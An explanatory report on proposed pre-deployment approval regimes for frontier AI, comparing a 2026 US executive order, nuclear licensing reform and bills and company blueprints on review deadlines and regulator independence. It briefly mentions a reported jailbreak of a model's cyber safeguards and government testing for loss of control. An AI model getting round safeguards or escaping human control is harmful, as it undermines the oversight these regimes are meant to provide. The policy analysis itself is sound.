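# Review deadlines and regulator independence in proposed approval regimes for frontier AI

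## What is a pre-deployment approval regime, and does one exist for frontier AI?

Under a pre-deployment approval regime, also called licensing, a company may not legally put a product into use until a public body permits it. In the United States, new medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors need this kind of approval. Several 2026 proposals, including bills in Congress, would extend the idea to the most capable AI models. A government body would test each model before release, and under some proposals it could refuse permission.

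The United States has no pre-deployment approval regime for AI today. It has a voluntary arrangement, created by President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, that lets developers show certain models to the government for up to 30 days. A binding version would have to specify how long a review may last, what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline, and who the reviewer is.

### Basic terms

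A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them, by what they can do in tests, or by both. Training takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Later checkpoints can behave differently from earlier ones, so the copy a tester examines may differ from the one customers eventually use.

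An evaluation is a structured test of a model. To measure hacking ability, for example, a tester might give the model programs with known flaws and count how many of the flaws it can find and exploit without help. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who can open an account. A jailbreak is a method of getting around safeguards. A thorough review covers both what the model can do with its safeguards off and how easily someone can defeat them.

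A developer typically uses a new model inside the company first, then offers it to a few customers, then opens it to everyone. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, which nobody can recall once other people have copied them. A law that requires review "before release" therefore has to specify which of these steps counts as release.

### Four kinds of power

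Public debate tends to confuse four powers a government might have over a model. They differ mainly in what the government can do if it dislikes what it finds.

In the mildest type of regime, a government body tests models but cannot block their release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 NIST announced that major technology companies would share unreleased models for national security and public safety testing. Later that month, *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reported that the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The British government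 founded its own AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. UK AISI is part of the government and also tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, without the power to block a release.

Under a pre-deployment approval regime, a product stays off the market until the regulator approves it. In the US, no company may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five members are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Nuclear licensing is a useful comparison for AI because the NRC has held a veto over a hazardous technology for half a century, and Congress and the White House have recently pressed it to decide faster. It is a poor comparison for pace because the NRC handles a small number of reactor projects that each take years, while AI developers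 release new models every few months or even weeks.

A stop order lets a government or court make a developer suspend the development, release or use of a model, but the developer needs no permission in advance. The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, has similar powers. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, and the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw one, but companies do not need its approval before releasing a model.

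The remaining power is auditing after release. An auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law or its own safety commitments, and the findings can lead to corrections, fines or bad publicity. Because the model is already in use by then, an audit is of limited help against harms that happen quickly.

A single body can hold several of these powers, and a weak power can grow into a stronger one. The possibility of such growth shaped much of the argument over the June order.

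### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order's official text was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it deals with the security of government computer systems and a voluntary clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Its immediate background was Anthropic's model Mythos. Anthropic said Mythos could exploit security vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace, and at first shared it only with a closed group of partners.

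Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult several White House offices and NIST on both.

The benchmark is used to identify a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as one, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The test covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was not especially good at hacking would fall outside the definition. Because the process is classified, outsiders cannot see the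 threshold, though the agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under confidentiality and security protections, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. This early access is meant to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

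The order's 30-day period comes before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* describes the window as up to 30 days before release, which a reader could easily take to mean public release. Under the order's text, the government could have a model for 30 days, and banks or hospitals could then have it for several more weeks before it goes on general sale. The order sets no length for that second stage.

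"Up to" also sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that offered three days of access would still be within the framework. The order attaches no consequence to the end of the period. It does not require the government to reach a finding or the developer to wait for one. Like most executive orders, it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials asked for more than 30 days.

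The final clause of section 3 bars anyone from reading the section as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for an approval regime, but the clause does not stop Congress from passing one or affect the powers that agencies hold under other laws.

### From 90 days to 30

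The White House planned to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* includes the full text of that draft, which is nearly identical to the signed order except that it allowed the government up to 90 days of access.

People who thought government testing had been too shallow argued for a longer window. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official who said that earlier evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained to officials what they expected a model to do. The official said the government now felt ready to test models on its own. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders also supported review, and had written to Trump to urge him to sign the order and to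 ask for more oversight of frontier models.

The companies were divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, according to Fortune (2026). Gold and Holmes reported that some of the companies in the talks wanted a shorter review period, such as 14 days. Industry sources told CNN that models were developing too rapidly for a long review (Gold, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*). Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) instead cites the New York Times for a window of 14 to 90 days. The draft that Gizmodo obtained contains only the 90-day ceiling, so the range may reflect two bargaining positions.

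David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI, opposed the draft altogether. According to Politico's account, relayed by Gizmodo, he told the president that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary framework might one day become mandatory. Trump said afterwards that the order "could've been a blocker". The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied Trump by telephone. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk and Meta denied this and said the conversations took place only after Trump had decided.

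A new version of the order appeared within two weeks, with a 30-day limit. According to a source for Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory. The same source credited Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, with the clause against licensing. That clause was already in the May draft, word for word, so any influence they had on it came before the signing collapsed. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the two versions and lists only two notable differences: the shorter window, and a change that routes NIST's advice through the Secretary of Commerce.

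Commentators disagree about how much the cut from 90 to 30 matters. Sacks called it a "game changer" because laboratories could now take part without delaying their releases (*Sacks Sets Record Straight*, on the partisan conservative site NewsBusters). BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, considered it a minor win for industry in an otherwise similar order, and thought there was still as much reason to fear that the voluntary framework would become mandatory. Lawyers at Skadden, writing from a neutral position, likewise advised in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

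None of these accounts includes an argument about how long the tests take. The companies cited the pace of development, and Sacks and Trump cited competition with China. Thirty days was a political compromise between 90 and 14 days, so it is not evidence that a competent review can be completed in a month.

### The order in practice

Two episodes in June showed how much the government could do without a licensing law. In one, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Citing national security authorities, he demanded that the company suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own staff, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig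 described the demand as the first known US use of export controls for such a purpose. Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The company called the jailbreak narrow and said the government had given it no detailed written support for its position. The administration relaxed the controls at the end of the month, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

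This was effectively a stop order, though it was not called one. It came after release, relied on a law unrelated to Executive Order 14409, and involved no published timetable or standard.

The second episode looked more like approval. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners before any wider launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of release. OpenAI had already been previewing the model with officials for a month. OpenAI then released it to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI put it more softly, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation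 with the government, and described the arrangement as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported. The arrangement was legally voluntary, but Anthropic's models were offline on government orders at the time, so a company in OpenAI's position had good reason to agree.

No later measure appears to have replaced the order as of early December 2026. The administration finalised the framework under the order in August but has not published it. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies volunteer for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this self-policing with the government scrutiny envisaged in the June order. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026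 and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures are a form of auditing and do not give any public body a veto.

The administration has also considered handing the work to industry. Officials circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation of frontier AI companies, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the effort lost momentum.

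## What did nuclear licensing reform do to review times and to the regulator's independence?

In 2019 and again in 2024, Congress told the NRC to license reactors faster, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered fixed deadlines. Reviews have become shorter, but since 2025 the White House has also gained much more control over the agency, partly through the order that set the deadlines. Anyone designing an approval regime for AI would want shorter reviews without the loss of independence, so it matters how each came about.

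### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

Until 1975 one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted nuclear power and judged whether reactors were safe. It paid for reactor research, encouraged utilities to build plants and then licensed them. Through the 1960s and early 1970s critics argued that the AEC's interest in expanding nuclear power gave it a reason to be lenient in safety reviews.

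The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It gave licensing and safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development work to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The officials who decided whether a reactor was safe were no longer responsible for the industry's growth.

### How a reactor application moves through the NRC

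The Kemmerer project in Wyoming is a recent, well-documented example. TerraPower wants to build a 345-megawatt reactor there that is cooled by liquid sodium instead of water.

A developer normally begins with pre-application talks, in which it explains the design to NRC staff and learns what evidence they will want. Published review times do not include these talks. TerraPower spent years on them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026).

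TerraPower filed its application in March 2024. NRC staff docketed it on 14 May 2024, meaning they found it complete enough to review. They planned to finish the safety evaluation 27 months later, in August 2026, according to *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*, a release from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster licensing.

Two reviews then ran at the same time. In the safety review, engineers examine the design, ask the company for any further information they need, and write up their findings. A standing panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), gives the commissioners a separate opinion on new designs. In the environmental review, staff study how the plant would affect its surroundings. For Kemmerer, the staff issued the final environmental statement in October 2025 and the safety evaluation in December,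 according to the NRC's (2026) announcement of the permit.

The five commissioners make the decision. They hold a hearing on a construction permit even if nobody objects to the plant, and they decide whether the staff's work supports the findings the law requires. On 4 March 2026 they authorised the Kemmerer permit. TerraPower may now build the plant, but it must apply for a separate licence to operate it.

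### The reforms of 2019, 2024 and 2025

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (NEIMA), which became law in January 2019, required the NRC to write a licensing framework suited to new types of reactor. The NRC finished that framework, known as Part 53, in March 2026, about 21 months before the act's deadline, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). NEIMA also dealt with the length of individual reviews, and the NRC responded with "generic milestone schedules", which were non-binding standard timetables for each kind of application.

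The ADVANCE Act of 2024 widened the NRC's purpose by requiring it to regulate efficiently, in a manner that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the NRC revised its mission statement to include enabling nuclear technology alongside safety and security. This brings the agency slightly closer to the AEC's role, although the NRC still does not fund or build reactors. The act also set a statutory deadline for one narrow class of application. The NRC must decide within 25 months of docketing when a company applies to build an already licensed design at an existing nuclear site.

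Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), on 23 May 2025. The order went much further. It gives the NRC at most 18 months for a final decision on an application to construct and operate a new reactor, and at most 12 months for an application to keep an existing reactor running. Both periods begin with "the first required step in the regulatory process", and the NRC may pause them only for a failure by the applicant.

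The order enforces each deadline with a fixed cap on review fees. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and Trump complained that longer reviews therefore bring in more fees. Under the caps, the agency bears the cost of an overrun instead of the applicant. The order provides no other consequence for missing a deadline, and the reactor stays unlicensed while the application is pending.

These limits differ in legal force:

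- The Part 53 deadline and the 25-month limit are law, and only Congress can change them.
- The 18-month and 12-month limits are instructions from a president. A later president could withdraw them, and the order gives applicants no right to sue when the NRC is late.
- The timetable that staff set for a single application, such as Kemmerer's 27 months, is a target that staff can revise by letter.

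The NRC has been writing parts of the order into its regulations, which are harder to undo than the order itself. In March 2026 it proposed fixed caps on certain fees, and the final fee rule took effect in August. New procedures for contested hearings also follow the 18-month and 12-month schedules and apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

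The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, treats even the 18-month deadline as close to a target. He told Reuters, "We will not issue a decision if it's not safe," and said staff would take more time where a case needed it (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

### Review times before and after the order

Most recent reviews have finished ahead of the NRC's own schedules.

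| Review | Planned | Actual or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, environmental statement | 24 months | 16 months |
| Kemmerer, safety evaluation | August 2026 | December 2025 |
| Kemmerer, commissioners' decision | End of 2025 (target revised in July 2025) | 4 March 2026 |
| Robinson plant, licence renewal | 12 months (limit in the order) | Under 12 months |
| First BWRX-300 small reactor, construction permit | 18 months | 14 months |
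| Orano enrichment plant, technical review | 30 April 2027 | June 2027 (estimate) |

The length of the Kemmerer review depends on which stages are counted. The NRC said its staff finished the technical review in less than 18 months, but the Breakthrough Institute's dates for docketing and the safety evaluation are slightly more than 18 months apart. The commissioners then took another three months to decide. The review lasted almost 22 months from docketing to decision, or about two years from filing. Kemmerer would therefore have missed the order's limit, which runs until the final decision and covers permission to operate as well as to build.

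The improvement also began before the order. In February 2025, three months before Trump signed it, the NRC told TerraPower that the draft safety evaluation was a month early and the final one should arrive in June 2026 instead of August (Nuclear News, *NRC gives TerraPower good news on Kemmerer construction permit*, 2025). The larger gain came after the order. In July 2025 the NRC moved its target for the decision to the end of that year, and it missed that target by about three months.

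In *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit*, TerraPower attributes the pace of the review to its complete application and quick answers, the dedication of NRC staff, NEIMA and Trump's orders. One case cannot show how much each factor contributed. An NRC official told Cowboy State Daily for *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) that Kemmerer was the seventh advanced-reactor design review of recent years, and that all seven had finished on time or early and within budget. The NRC had issued permits for three much smaller advanced reactors between December 2023 and November 2024, before the order. The order probably accelerated a trend already under way.

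The NRC (2026) described the Robinson licence renewal as its fastest ever. Some of the time saved on renewals came from staff relying more on short environmental assessments in place of full environmental impact statements. Nieh acknowledged to reporters that the shorter route has no public comment period on a draft and no public meeting, according to Power Magazine. People who want to object have to use the contested-hearing process instead.

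The BWRX-300 permit would be the clearest success, but the evidence for it is weaker. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article in favour of the reforms, gives the 14-month figure and says the NRC had earlier estimated 36 months for the same licence. For comparison, it says the NRC took nearly four years to license the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

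A deadline does not help much when the applicant causes the delay. Orano, which wants to enrich uranium in Tennessee, won an accelerated schedule partly because its plant was supposed to resemble one the NRC had seen before. The company answered only about half of the staff's questions before asking for more time, and the staff found fewer similarities between the plants than expected, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026). The new estimate still implies a review of about 13 months, compared with the 18 to 20 months such reviews used to take.

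Faster licensing has not yet led to a power plant being finished on time. TerraPower received its permit for Kemmerer early but expects to finish the plant in 2030, three years later than the Energy Department's original target.

### The NRC's deadline for its own rules

The order also required the NRC to revise all its regulations, proposing the new rules by 23 February 2026 and finishing them, with the accompanying guidance, by 23 November 2026. In March NRC officials said they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By May the agency had finished 5 of 27 planned rules, and Nieh conceded that some would be late. He blamed the work of processing public comments and the length of White House review.

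The best public record of the delay is the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's tracker, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which uses the NRC's own planning pages. As of 1 September 2026, 15 of the 28 rules listed under the order had planned final dates in 2027. They included the rules that matter most for new reactors, which cover licensing, radiation protection, environmental review and microreactors. The tracker's December 2025 edition had shown the environmental rule as due in June 2026, but by September 2026 the date had moved to February 2027.

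The NRC also missed the earlier deadline for nearly all the proposals. Its list of 12 March, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, gave 20 April as the date for proposing the main reactor-licensing rule, but the agency published the proposal on 16 July.

The NRC finished some pieces on time. It published the hearing rule on 3 November, and guidance on reactor designs already authorised by the Energy or Defense Department took effect on 23 November itself. The whole effort has also been much faster than usual. A senior NRC official told reporters that the agency normally handles three to six rules a year and spends five to seven years on each, but had 33 in progress in May 2026. The deadline was unrealistic for about half the rules, but it still seems to have cut years off the work.

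### Political control since 2025

When Trump signed the order, the White House said it would not remove any of the five commissioners, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Three weeks later, in June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission under President Biden and whose term had years to run. Commissioners serve fixed five-year terms so that they can make unpopular decisions without losing their jobs, and Hanson's dismissal gave the remaining members reason to doubt that protection. In January 2026 Trump appointed Nieh chairman, a month after Nieh, a former NRC inspector, had joined the commission.

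In February 2025, Executive Order 14215 also gave the White House power to review the NRC's significant rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's budget office, reviews such rules from ordinary departments but historically did not review those from independent agencies. OIRA now reviews each significant NRC rule before the agency proposes it and again before the agency makes it final.

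The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker for Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) puts the average OIRA review at 70 days, including four reviews that were still open on 1 September, one of which had lasted almost a year. The 20 finished reviews averaged about 63 days and ranged from 11 to 211. Trump had added the OIRA review step three months before he gave the NRC a deadline for its rules, and it helped make the NRC late. OIRA influences the standards that later licences have to meet, but it does not review individual licences.

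The order also required the NRC to consult its "DOGE Team", staff linked to Trump's Department of Government Efficiency, on reorganising the agency and to work with them on the rules. One of them, the lawyer Seth Cohen, sat on the steering committee for the rule rewrite and later became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, according to Freedom Bunker. Cohen denied that the aim was to shrink the agency. His move still raises a concern about independence, because the Energy Department promotes nuclear power and the 1974 split was meant to separate promotion from regulation.

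Trump's order addressed the science of radiation as well as procedure. US rules assume that any dose of radiation carries risk in proportion to its size, and they require plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already below the legal limits. The order called both ideas flawed and directed the NRC to reconsider them. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the "as low as reasonably achievable" requirement.

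In Federal News Network's *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026), Nieh defended the change by comparing the old rule to telling drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road that already has a speed limit. He said that the dose limits would stay the same, but a letter to him of 18 September, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), points out that the proposal would let plants request higher public dose limits in certain circumstances. Of the president's instructions, this one bears most directly on independence, because he announced his own view before telling the agency to revisit its position. An agency that is only given a short deadline can still reach its own view of the evidence.

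The NRC is also narrowing the role of its expert committee, the ACRS. A rule published on 17 November 2026 would confine the committee to the reviews the agency thinks the law requires, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The committee would lose its role in licence renewals and its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, said the rule was consistent with the committee's mission.

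The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, cited by Freedom Bunker. Nine in ten of those who left had retired or resigned, and the NRC dismissed only four people. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell as telling Congress that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows".

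The same GAO report found that most of the people it consulted, inside and outside the NRC, had no concerns about safety or the timeliness of reviews. The GAO said it was too soon to assess whether the new procedures had made up for the lost staff.

### The case for the reforms and the case against

Reformers point out that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete, while only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. Trump's order argues that the regulator's caution also did harm, because the power plants that replaced nuclear ones pollute too. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of Constellation, the largest US operator of nuclear plants, complained at the signing that companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones". Congress had already demanded more efficient regulation, with support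 from both parties.

The historical part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because cheap natural gas also made nuclear plants hard to justify. Companies abandoned most of the applications they prepared in the late 2000s, and a faster NRC would not have saved all of those projects. Recent reviews are better evidence for the reformers, because they show that the agency could review applications faster than it had.

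Nieh says the NRC follows the administration's general policies, as other agencies do, but still makes its own regulatory decisions. He summed this up at a Politico event as "Independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026).

Critics think the line between policy and decisions is no longer clear. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded in September 2026 that Trump's nuclear orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, Murphy reported. It pointed in particular to White House approval of regulatory changes. Former NRC chairs, including Allison Macfarlane, have also criticised the administration's treatment of the agency. The September letter to Nieh supports efficient regulation in principle, but its signatories doubt that the NRC has studied the combined effect of changing so many rules at once. They asked for every formal objection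 that NRC staff had filed.

The critics have the stronger case on the NRC's formal independence. A president has dismissed a commissioner before the commissioner's term ended, White House officials review the agency's rules, and an executive order has pushed it towards particular conclusions about radiation. Nieh may still be right that the commissioners have decided each licence on its merits, and nothing in the Kemmerer record suggests otherwise. But protections for the agency's independence would matter most if its staff wanted to refuse a reactor that the White House favoured, and no such case has come to light.

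Nobody can yet measure whether safety has fallen. The new commercial reactors approved under the faster schedules are not running, and many of the new rules are not yet in force. Serious reactor accidents are also so rare that the risk could rise a good deal without a visible change in the accident record.

### What carries over to AI

The NRC became faster mainly by preparing earlier and by working with applicants who knew what it wanted. An AI reviewer could do something similar by testing checkpoints during training and agreeing on methods before the final model exists. This work would still count as review time, even if the official count began later. The Kemmerer review took 18, 22 or 24 months depending on the start and end points chosen, and in a 30-day AI review, a similar ambiguity could amount to most of the allotted time.

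The deadlines and the political control were separate changes. Congress pressed for speed in 2019 and 2024 without giving the president new power over the commissioners. In 2025, the president exerted control by dismissing a commissioner, having the White House review the NRC's rules, and giving the agency instructions about the science. Deadlines require none of these steps, so a statute could give an AI reviewer a short deadline and still protect its members and technical standards. The NRC's experience also suggests that fixed terms alone are not enough protection.

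Fee caps would work only for a reviewer funded by fees from the companies it reviews. Losing fee income would not penalize a taxpayer-funded body such as CAISI.

The 18-month limit itself would not suit frontier AI, because developers release new models far too often for reviews that long. The NRC also works from detailed standards and decades of operating experience, so applicants can know in advance roughly what they have to prove. AI reviewers would have to develop much of their standard while applying it.

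Reactor licensing has a further safeguard that AI release lacks. After the NRC grants a construction permit, the plant takes years to build and needs a second licence, so the NRC has time to discover that it was wrong before the plant operates. A developer can deploy an approved model, or irreversibly publish its weights, on the day of the decision.

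## What deadlines and procedures do the proposed laws contain?

Most of the time limits in the federal proposals cover how long the government can hold a model back or how soon someone must report a problem. Few limit how long a test may take. The clearest exception is OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which would require government testing before release and give the testers a deadline. If they missed it, the developer could release its model anyway.

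Only one of the proposals, a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, is plainly an approval regime, and she has not yet turned it into a bill. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is close to being one. The others require testing or audits but include no veto, or let officials or a judge issue stop orders. Congress has passed none of them.

### Where the proposals stand

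Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects some help from sceptical Republicans but notes Trump's hostility to anything that might slow the industry.

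The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party and a referral to two committees. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The biggest change concerns preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She published a summary on 19 November but not the text, according to Broadband Breakfast's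 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The procedures below are those of the July bill.

A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), is before the Homeland Security Committee. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

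Two other House plans are at an earlier stage. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jayapal released her framework, the National AI Charter Act, on 1 October.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published proposals of their own, and Anthropic has also shown lawmakers a draft bill.

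### The main proposals compared

A dash means that the step does not apply or that its terms are unclear.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who reviews | Time allowed | If time runs out | Who can stop a release | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint (June 2026) | Planned release of a frontier model | CAISI | Deadline set in statute | Developer may release | CAISI cannot | — |
| Anthropic framework (June 2026) | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Independent evaluator, then an agency | No fixed period | — | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | Expedited court review |
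| Anthropic draft bill (October 2026) | Imminent risk of large-scale harm | Independent evaluator paid by the developer | 72 hours to report a finding | — | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | — |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed private evaluator, then the Secretary of Commerce | Provisional order of up to 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | The order lapses | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce hearing, then federal court once an order is final |
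| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Breach of a safety duty | Third-party auditor | — | — | A court could order compliance | — |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | A reported incident | Department of Homeland Security | 15 days to report the incident | — | Department of Homeland Security | — |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Deployment of a very large model | Department of Energy | No limit | — | A developer that does not take part may not deploy | — |
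| National AI Charter framework (October 2026) | Release of a high-risk system | Federal testing facility | — | — | Federal government | — |

### OpenAI's blueprint

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the text of OpenAI's blueprint with a commentary. Khan works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The blueprint would require developers to submit frontier models to CAISI before releasing them. CAISI would test for severe risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would also look for signs that people could lose control of the model, and for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

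CAISI could not refuse a release, however bad the results, so the deadline matters less than it would under an approval regime. The results would give the government and the developer more information about the model, but if CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without them.

Khan argues that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If several companies submitted models in the same month, an understaffed CAISI might miss all its deadlines, and the companies would have complied with the law without anyone completing a test.

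Researchers have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and the blueprint leaves CAISI to develop methods later, together with the companies it would test. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this first, the state rules could disappear years before the federal tests were ready.

Other parts of the blueprint might put pressure on a developer that released a model after a bad result. OpenAI proposes annual outside audits and says developers should not get blanket protection from liability for severe harms. Khan thinks liability would give the other duties consequences, but the blueprint states liability only as a principle, so lawmakers would have to write the standard.

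### Anthropic's framework, draft bill and November outline

Anthropic has put forward three proposals since June, and they differ in how easily the government could block a model.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would produce a risk report at least every six months and a separate safety document, called a system card, for each significant release. It would also have to engage an independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the company's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and would publish a review of the latest report.

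The framework lists giving an evaluator insufficient time or access as a violation that a government agency could act on. A developer that gave its evaluator two days with a complicated model could be fined or barred from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. This is the only one of the proposals that treats a rushed evaluation as the developer's fault. However, it sets no minimum or maximum length for an evaluation, so someone would still have to decide how much time is sufficient.

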